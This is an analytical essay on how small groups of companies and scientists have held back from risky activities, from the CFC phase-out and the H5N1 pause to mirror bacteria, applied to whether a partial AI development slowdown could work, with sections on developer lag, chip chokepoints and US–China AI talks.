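The treaty set the direction of the phase-out, but companies accounted for much of its speed. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner traces what CFC producers and their customers did after 1987. Atochem had opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, but it and the other large producers declared their support soon after governments signed. Thirteen producers pooled their toxicity tests on possible replacements while competing fiercely to bring them to market.

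Hoechst, Germany's biggest producer, accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988. In April 1989, more than a year before the London meeting, it announced that it would stop production by 1995. CFCs brought in only about 0.5 per cent of its turnover, and its managers did not want more bad publicity over them. Hoechst stopped in 1994, before any of its competitors. Its decision also helped the German government press for an early deadline in Europe, where Britain and France had been holding back. Some producers that had not volunteered in 1986 had therefore done so by 1989, though the treaty and DuPont's announcement had already made the direction clear.

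Customers differed much more than producers did. Makers of foam food packaging acted fastest. In April 1988, 15 American companies promised to stop using the most damaging CFCs by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. McDonald's and other chains had warned that they would otherwise stop buying from them. The replacement blowing agent did about 95 per cent less damage to ozone and cost only slightly more. These firms accounted for only about 2 per cent of American CFC use, so their pledge mattered mainly as an example.

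Electronics was a much larger success. Manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 and at first insisted that nothing else would work. The American military, the largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents. But the solvent was a tiny part of the product's cost, and the manufacturers had no close ties to the chemical industry and were used to changing their processes. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a partner announced a cleaning agent derived from a natural product, and other firms soon followed with alternatives. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

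In refrigeration, by contrast, use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Refrigerator makers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a replacement. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German firm to build refrigerators that ran on hydrocarbons instead, and four years later the technology had 90 per cent of the German household market. American safety rules kept it out of the United States.

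Falkner concludes that industry's progress limited what governments thought they could demand. In 1989 a UN technical panel reported that companies could cut CFC use by more than 95 per cent by 2000, and the London deadline followed. He also argues that the treaty was strictest about products industry had already found ways to do without, while chemical companies obtained much later deadlines for products they still needed to sell, such as the HCFCs they were marketing as replacements.

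Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15 per cent of the old uses had moved to similar fluorine-based chemicals. In the rest, users had switched to other technologies, reduced leaks or stopped.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

The 1996 phase-out deadline came before many owners had replaced their equipment. American carmakers estimated that 140 million cars on the road had air conditioners that used CFCs, and they only began to fit CFC-free systems in 1994. DuPont had planned to stop making CFCs that year, but the US government, worried about angry drivers, asked it to continue for another year.

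Demand for CFCs created a black market. By 1995 the American tax on CFCs had passed 5 dollars a pound, several times what producers had charged for the gas in 1987. Developing countries could still make CFCs legally under their grace period, and Russia kept making them after its deadline. Smugglers often labelled new gas as recycled, because trade in recycled CFCs was legal.

Nobody measured the illegal trade directly. Rough estimates, based on mismatched customs records and disappointing sales of substitutes, suggest that 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year entered the United States illegally in the mid-1990s. That would be around a tenth of recorded world consumption in 1996, a serious amount but small compared with the fall of nearly a million tonnes over the previous decade.

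American prosecutions and falling demand reduced the trade. Other governments also paid Russia to close its factories and threatened it with trade restrictions, and Russia closed them by the end of 2000. Payments and trade threats thus helped in dealing with a member that openly broke the rules, as well as in persuading countries to join.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The treaty relies on governments to report their countries' production, so the official figures omit any factory that hides from its government. Barrett wrote in 2009 that compliance was "nearly perfect", but within a few years it no longer was.

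Scientists know fairly well how fast CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, and they monitor its concentration at remote sites around the world. If the concentration falls more slowly than that rate implies, somebody must still be emitting the gas. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), or a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

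To find the source, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues combined frequent measurements of CFC-11 from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of the wind that had carried the air there. In 2019 they reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest, partly because many regions had no suitable stations. Undercover investigators from an environmental group had already found Chinese companies using CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

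After the Chinese government increased its inspections, Montzka's team found that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. Most of the remaining emissions were leaks from old foam and equipment. The illegal production may have added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in such products, a range so wide that the eventual damage is hard to judge.

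Scientists therefore exposed the cheating without the cheats' cooperation, and publicity was enough to reverse most of it within about a year. But they took about six years to notice and report it, and in the repeated game described earlier, six years would be a very long head start. The trade rule did not help, because it was designed to deter countries from staying outside the treaty, not to catch companies that broke the rules within a member country.

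### Results

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 countries had phased out 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so the ozone layer recovers far more slowly than production falls. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, around 2045 over the Arctic and around 2066 over Antarctica.

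## What happened when other small groups tried to hold back?

The 1974 moratorium and the Montreal Protocol are famous because they worked, so we can learn little from them about how often small groups succeed. Suppose such groups manage to hold back one time in five, and people remember nine in ten of the successes but only one in ten of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, they would remember 18 successes and 8 failures, and might conclude that restraint works about 70 per cent of the time. These figures are only an illustration, but the bias is probably real. If Berg's later letter had not succeeded, hardly anyone would know that Robert Pollack drafted a letter about tumour viruses and never sent it.

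According to *The Biorisk Question*, an essay by the biotechnology company Asimov, Berg himself thought the Asilomar model "would not succeed today" as well as it had 25 years earlier, partly because the scientists back then had settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form.

Six other episodes had more varied results, including an outright failure and a case in which rivals apparently cooperated to avoid a safety measure. These episodes are not a random sample either, since all six are well documented.

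### Carmakers and pollution controls

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing or fitting equipment that reduced air pollution. They shared their patents on such equipment royalty-free and, according to the complaint, agreed to introduce each device on a common date. Under this arrangement, no company had to bear the cost alone, and regulators could not point to one carmaker as proof that the others could do better.

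The complaint described three attempts at delay. The first involved a valve that sends fumes from the engine's crankcase back into the cylinders to burn. The companies had already fitted it to new cars in California, but in 1961 they allegedly agreed to hold it back in the rest of the country until the 1963 models, although some had been willing to fit it a year sooner. According to the complaint, they then delayed an improved version and, early in 1964, agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models.

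The last attempt failed because of outsiders. California law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had approved at least two workable devices, whoever made them. In June 1964 the state approved four, all from independent manufacturers. The carmakers then announced that they could fit exhaust controls to their 1966 models after all.

The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the allegations. If they are accurate, the agreement was the easiest kind to keep. Customers would not pay much more for a cleaner exhaust, so a carmaker had little to gain by breaking it, and its rivals would have noticed a new device on its cars almost at once. Most of the harm fell on people outside the agreement.

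In a similar, more recent case, the European Commission found in 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded for more than five years over the systems that clean diesel exhaust. They had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so. In these cases, having few actors made it easier to coordinate against safety.

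### Ethyl's year without leaded petrol

General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops petrol engines from knocking. That October five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General held a conference that led to an expert investigation.

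The committee had only about seven months. It examined drivers and garage workers in Ohio, some of whom used leaded petrol, and found no clear case of poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban if suitable regulations controlled the product's distribution and use. It also warned that harm might appear after longer exposure, and recommended that the government continue the research. Ethyl went back on sale that year. The government did not pay for the follow-up studies, and for decades the industry funded most of the research. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

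Ethyl controlled the product, so it could pause without coordinating with anyone or losing customers to a rival. It could stop within months of the deaths, but it could also restart as soon as the committee gave it permission. The committee treated the lack of proven harm after a short period as a reason to resume, even though lead was already a well-known poison. The outcome of a pause that ends with a review depends heavily on how much evidence the reviewers demand and how long they have to collect it.

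### Physicists and the secret of fission

Physicists learned early in 1939 that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other nuclei, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, asked colleagues not to publish results on these neutrons so that Germany would not learn of them. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group.

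Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University sent their results to a journal but asked it to delay publication. British physicists were willing to help. Joliot-Curie's group had already published one paper on the neutrons released by fission in March. Joliot-Curie replied to an American proposal to withhold further results that it was reasonable but too late, because a news service had already told the American press about similar work. His group published again in April, estimating that each fission released more than three neutrons. The Americans then released their papers too. Within days of the April paper, scientists in Germany wrote to their government about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

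Only a few groups had to agree to secrecy, but one refusal was enough to defeat it. In Schelling's terms, secrecy is an extreme case because the smallest group that can usefully hold back is everyone who has the result. Once one group publishes, the others lose credit for their discoveries and gain nothing from their silence.

In 1940 a similar effort worked. From that summer, American journal editors sent papers on fission to a committee organised by the physicist Gregory Breit, which asked scientists to postpone publication. Papers on plutonium submitted in 1941 appeared only in 1946. The war had made the danger much easier to believe, and the American government had begun to pay for uranium research. The French group was no longer a competitor, since Germany had occupied Paris and two of the group's leading members had fled to Britain. Breit's committee also worked through the journals,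 so it did not need a promise from every physicist.

The physicists withheld their results but continued the research, partly to build a bomb before Germany did, so their success is weak evidence that scientists can stop a dangerous activity. Their secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a weapon.

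Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Grace concluded Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success, although his campaign probably contributed to the later censorship. The philosopher Toby Ord is more sceptical, because Soviet spies obtained key secrets even from the wartime bomb project.

### The flu researchers' pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died. According to Asimov, just four mutations were enough in one of the experiments, so both the virus and the written results were hazardous.

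In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them. The pause lasted a year, during which surveillance and vaccine work continued and both teams published their findings. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over in countries whose governments had decided how to regulate the work. Laboratories with American funding had to wait a little longer, until the US government finished its new rules for reviewing grants.

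No one is known to have broken the pause. The experiments required secure laboratories, which few groups had, and those groups relied largely on public money. The NIH had helped to fund both teams, so a scientist who ignored the pause would have risked offending an important funder. Still, no funder required the scientists to join the pause at the start, and they kept to it for six times as long as they had promised.

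The American government later imposed a much longer pause. From October 2014 to December 2017 it stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. In July 2026 it went further and prohibited federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful, with serious consequences for society (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH describes this as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Wain-Hobson, who writes for a group that campaigns for tighter rules, says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the policy covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

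A funder can also stop more research than it needs to. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the new categories were too broad and would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects that agencies had suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2012 volunteers had paused a much narrower range of research.

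### 3M, PFOA and the factories elsewhere

For decades the American company 3M made PFOS, a chemical used in Scotchgard stain repellents and some firefighting foams. PFOS hardly breaks down, and in the late 1990s 3M found it in the blood of people with no connection to its factories. In May 2000 the company announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals, which it did by the end of 2002. These chemicals brought in about 2 per cent of 3M's sales, roughly the share that CFCs had contributed to DuPont's. 3M presented the decision as voluntary, but EPA officials said they had pressed the company and would have acted if it had not.

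3M also stopped making a related chemical, PFOA, which DuPont had been buying from it to make Teflon. DuPont responded by making its own at a new plant in North Carolina, so 3M's withdrawal moved some of the production to DuPont.

The EPA next tried to cover the whole group. In 2006 it invited eight large companies, including 3M and DuPont, to cut their PFOA emissions and the PFOA in their products by 95 per cent from 2000 levels by 2010, and to work towards eliminating both by 2015. All eight joined and reported that they had met the goals. They had good reasons to join, since the EPA could regulate them, DuPont was already facing lawsuits over contaminated drinking water, and the companies could switch to replacements. Some of those replacements were also persistent, and one that DuPont adopted, GenX, later turned up in the river that supplies drinking water to part of North Carolina.

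The programme covered the leading producers in the United States, Europe and Japan, but not producers in every country that could make the chemicals. Chinese manufacturers expanded their production of PFOS and PFOA after 3M left the market, and other Asian producers made PFOA. Governments added PFOS to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, in 2009 and PFOA in 2019, with exemptions for some uses, but production had begun to move long before. The Montreal Protocol had discouraged such moves by threatening to restrict trade with non-members, which the EPA's programme could not do.

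### Mirror bacteria: restraint before the technology exists

Many biological molecules exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, predators and many antibiotics depend on the shape of molecules, so they might fail to recognise or stop the bacterium.

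In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Several of them had previously treated making such bacteria as a long-term goal, according to JCVI, an American genomics institute. Like Berg, Cohen and Boyer in 1974, they were asking others to give up work that they had wanted to do themselves.

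Researchers have given up little by holding back so far, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years. Accounts differ on whether anybody is trying. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reports that no group is known to be working on a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China have funded projects, some as recently as 2019. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that scientists "have begun early work towards creating mirror bacteria". The accounts may differ partly because they define such work differently, since chemists make mirror enzymes and other components for different purposes, and those components would also be useful steps towards a mirror cell.

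Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that studies mirror proteins, thinks the debate is easier than most because the useful technology and the dangerous one are different. He told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs and pose little danger, whereas mirror bacteria would be dangerous and not very useful. Scientists could therefore give up the bacteria and keep most of the benefits.

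They have not agreed where to stop. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image copy of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. It would make mirror proteins easier to manufacture, but a mirror cell would also need one. Oehm wants the line drawn well short of a living bacterium, because if it were drawn just before disaster, even a small breach would put the world at risk. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would rather nobody made the ribosome, but could accept it if nobody ever put one into a living or synthetic cell. Components like this will probably be the main test of the restraint, because somebody would have to give up a useful product.

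A few scientists also doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. He expects mirror organisms to be far less virulent than drug-resistant pathogens. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium to test, and making one would create the danger that the warning is about. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where Fady works, instead offers grants for research on how immune systems and antibiotics interact with mirror molecules.

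Many organisations have endorsed restraint, but few have imposed it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at Asilomar's fiftieth-anniversary conference signed an appeal against creating mirror life, and that a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In 2026 an American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, jointly stated that mirror organisms should never exist, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026). Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders as an early step.

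The American policy of July 2026 added some enforcement. A footnote lists the creation of mirror organisms among the research that federal agencies may not fund. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and institutions with federal grants must report such work even if someone else pays for it. But the U.S. Government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop the research at every American organisation. The policy also does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country or entity of concern.

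American funding rules cannot bind laboratories that depend on other governments or private money. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a RAND report that recommends engaging China directly and being open about the research, because capable scientists work in many countries and secrecy would cause suspicion. The report also warns that some people might still try to create mirror life, either because they reject the scientific concerns or because they think they could control the organism as a weapon. Mirror life is so far a case of early agreement, and it is unknown whether the agreement will last.

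### Few actors, and somebody behind them

| Case | Actors | What they held back | How long | What supported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US carmakers | 4 companies | Pollution controls | About a year for each of two devices, as alleged | A shared interest in avoiding the cost |
| Ethyl | 1 company | Sales of its lead additive | About a year | Local bans and a federal review |
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories | Publication | Weeks | Only personal appeals |
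| Fission, 1940 | American laboratories and journals | Publication | Until after the war | Journal editors, then the government |
| H5N1 flu | 39 researchers | Experiments that made the virus spread more easily | A year | Reputation, with public funders in the background |
| PFOS and PFOA | 1 company, then 8 | Production, emissions and use | Lasting for these companies | Pressure from the EPA |
| Mirror bacteria | Every laboratory that might try | Creation of the organism | Since December 2024 | Scientific opinion, and a US funding ban since 2026 |

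Having few actors seems to make agreement easier, whether or not the agreement favours safety. Four carmakers could coordinate for years, and one company could suspend leaded petrol by itself. But the number of actors is a poor guide to whether restraint lasts. Restraint among a few physics laboratories broke down within weeks in 1939, while 39 flu researchers held back for a year.

Support from a funder or regulator is a better guide to whether restraint lasts, though it does not fit every case. The carmakers kept their alleged agreement without such support, even as regulators pushed the other way. Holding back saved them money, so an enforcer is probably needed only when restraint costs the participants something. Ethyl's pause ended because a public authority allowed it to end, so official involvement can shorten a pause as well as extend it. The EPA backed the PFOA programme, but production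 continued abroad, where the agency had no authority.

The flu pause and the 1974 moratorium are more serious exceptions. Both kept scientists from work they wanted to do, and no funder or regulator required either at the outset. But the flu pause lasted a year and the moratorium seven months, and official rules replaced both. In these cases, reputation was enough to sustain restraint for about a year, and difficult restraint that lasted much longer had government backing. With so few examples, this is only a reasonable guess.

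Economists have studied price-fixing cartels more systematically. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed many studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. They found no simple relationship between an industry's concentration and the success of its cartels. New competitors and changing market conditions threatened cartels more than cheating did. The PFOS case fits that finding, since production could move to companies outside the arrangement without anyone breaking a promise.

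Cartels raise their members' profits, however, so they are closer to the carmakers' agreement than to costly restraint. *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, examines a costly kind of restraint, the American chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care. Its members reduced their relative toxic emissions more slowly than non-members did. The programme had more than a hundred members, so it is weak evidence about small groups. But it did not punish members that fell short at the time, and the result suggests that a public promise without penalties can attract companies that want the reputation more than the restraint.

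## How many AI developers would a slowdown have to include?

As with PFOA, an agreement to slow AI could fail because of developers outside it. Whether it did would depend on who could continue while the leaders slowed down.

One workable rule is to count any developer whose best model scores at least as well as the world's best model did six months earlier. The scores could come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests of AI models into a single measure and is produced by Epoch AI, a research institute.

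### Five companies, or about ten

| Developer | Country | Ownership | Within six months of the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | Public benefit corporation | Yes |
| Google | United States | Part of the listed company Alphabet | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Listed company | Probably |
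| xAI | United States | Part of Elon Musk's SpaceX | Probably |
| Z.ai | China | Listed company | On the line |
| Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi | China | Two start-ups and two listed companies | Near the line or a little behind |

The answers for Meta, xAI and the last four companies are estimates. The Chinese developers are hard to classify because their lag falls on both sides of the six-month cutoff. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

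How far Z.ai lags behind the leading developers depends on the test. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, its model GLM-5.2 matched a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb (2026) in *How far behind is open-source AI*. But a newer Z.ai model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026. A slowdown would therefore have to include five companies on a strict reading and about ten on a generous one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the industry less encouragingly, as having "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI.

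Ten developers is close to the number of CFC producers that tested substitutes together, which was 13, and far below the number of laboratories that could have broken the 1974 moratorium. All ten are in the United States or China, so two governments would have authority over all of them.

However, a partial slowdown in AI could achieve less than a partial cut in CFCs did. DuPont made a quarter of the world's CFCs, and every tonne it gave up meant less damage to the ozone layer, as long as no other company made that tonne instead. If the main danger in AI comes from the most capable model that anybody builds, a slowdown by nine companies out of ten only delays the danger until the tenth builds that model.

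### How long does a lead last?

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, but the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a model has typically held it for about seven weeks. Some of these changes may have been companies overtaking their own models. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one company to another.

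Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. The four-month average covers a different period from the seven-month average lag for Chinese models, so the two can differ even though Z.ai's models are both Chinese and open-weight.

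The true lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares scores on public and private tests and concludes that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months. A lag also measures how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. The follower could need longer than that to reach the leaders' current position if the next steps are harder.

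### How much time could a partial slowdown gain?

Suppose some developers agree to slow down and the outsiders are g months behind them. The participants cut their pace to a fraction s of normal, and the outsiders move at a fraction f of normal. Each month the outsiders close f − s months of the gap, so they catch up after

**T = g / (f − s) months.**

By then the slowdown has delayed the participants by (1 − s) × T months. The table assumes a seven-month lead, roughly the Chinese lag according to Epoch's figures.

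| Participants' pace | Outsiders' pace | Outsiders catch up after | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Normal | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half | Normal | 14 months | 7 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 28 months | 14 months |
| Half | Half | Never | No limit |

If the outsiders keep their normal pace, the delay gained always equals the lead, because f is 1 and the formula reduces to g. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains no more time. One American company acting alone might have a two-month lead, so it could gain about two months. All five American companies together could gain about seven.

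This falls short of what supporters of a slowdown want. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes for "an extra year or two" to make models safer before they reach critical levels of capability. By his own account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a 12-month slowdown would reach only the low end of his range and would use up the American companies' whole lead.

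If the participants have a seven-month lead and work at half pace, they gain a year only if the outsiders slow to about 79 per cent of their normal pace, and two years only if the outsiders slow to about 65 per cent. The Chinese developers would therefore have to slow by between a fifth and about a third, less than the Americans.

The calculation assumes steady progress, so it may overestimate how well a partial slowdown would work. Amodei believes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If he is right, a developer outside the slowdown would speed up as its own models improved, and could close the last few months of the gap faster than the first few.

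### Would the followers slow down anyway?

There is a reasonable case that f would fall without any agreement. Followers read leaders' papers, hire their staff and train on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. They also learn from leaders which approaches work, so they can avoid the ones that fail. If much of followers' speed comes from copying, they should slow down when leaders do. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

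Chinese developers have stayed between four and 14 months behind the Americans since 2023 and have never taken the lead. One would expect this if they were copying, but also if they were capable companies with fewer chips, advancing at the same speed as the Americans. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a slowdown, and the lag alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

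Copying is a weak explanation for the other American companies, because they have repeatedly taken the lead from one another, which a company that only copied could not do. Even for the Chinese developers, the protection would be temporary, because they could keep copying until they reached the leader and would then need only a small step of their own to pass it. Followers would probably slow down somewhat, especially as they caught up, so the table's third row is more plausible than its second for China. Planning on any particular figure would be risky.

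### Chips as a chokepoint

AI developers have no common funder like the NIH, but they all need advanced chips, and few companies can make them.

| What developers need | Main suppliers | Governments best placed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia designs most AI chips; Google and Amazon also design their own | United States |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC makes most of the advanced chips | Taiwan, United States |
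| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML is the only maker | Netherlands, United States |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers | United States |

Lithography has the fewest suppliers, with a single company serving the whole world, but controls on it would take effect most slowly because a ban on new machines would leave existing factories running. Cloud computing controls would work fastest because a provider can cut off a customer at once, but Google would be policing its own competitors, and the largest developers can build their own data centres. Chips probably offer the best balance, though governments would have to impose the limits because suppliers earn money from every sale.

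Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could restrain AI in this way if they act soon. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He proposes prohibiting training runs above a set amount of computing, gathering all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and tracking new chips from the factory. Most of the world's AI computing power is already in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. How well outsiders could monitor the chips is a separate problem.

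Barnett also describes several ways the chokepoint could weaken. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, and he cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At those rates, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take between about 1,700 and 33,000 next year and between 28 and 11,000 the year after. That range is too wide for anyone to set a lasting limit with confidence. If algorithms improve at close to the faster rate, a slowdown that restricted chips but not research on algorithms might delay progress only briefly.

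Chips that governments cannot find are another weakness. Smugglers leave no formal records, states that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and armed forces may refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites. Barnett thinks a completely new way of making chips is unlikely to emerge soon, because manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

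Chip controls are much less useful for controlling a model that already exists. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so no government can recall one after its release. A slowdown could stop developers from publishing better models, but those already released would remain available.

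Barnett mentions a second possible chokepoint, the relatively small number of researchers who can meaningfully advance the frontier. A government would find it hard to recruit many of them in secret. The influential biologists in 1974 were also a small group, but for AI this advantage would shrink as AI systems took over more of the research.

### What the United States does with the chokepoint

The American government already restricts chip exports, but it does so to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the second-tier H200. On 16 November the Commerce Department added a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the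 United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. These limits therefore restrict the developers that are behind but not the leading ones.

In the formula above, such controls raise g, giving American companies more room to slow down if they choose to. They also give China a reason to make its own chips, which would remove the chokepoint. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to their efforts to build their own supply and estimates that they are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, though he has an interest in presenting the policy as a success. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that President Trump has acknowledged that China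 will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to sell them.

China has its own leverage. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November, and in the same month it threatened countermeasures over the chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

The Montreal Protocol used trade to reward countries that joined. American chip controls, by contrast, do not depend on whether Chinese developers behave safely, so they give China no reason to join a slowdown. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which leaves open what China would get in return.

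### The US–China talks by December 2026

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

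The channel covers accidents, and on 17 November it was still not publicly known who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Such an exchange would be useful groundwork for a common safety standard.

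Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI and did not mention chips. Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, though he opposes any international regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

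Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the United States and China can achieve together, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. The short US lead makes Chinese participation necessary, but it may therefore also make that participation harder to secure.

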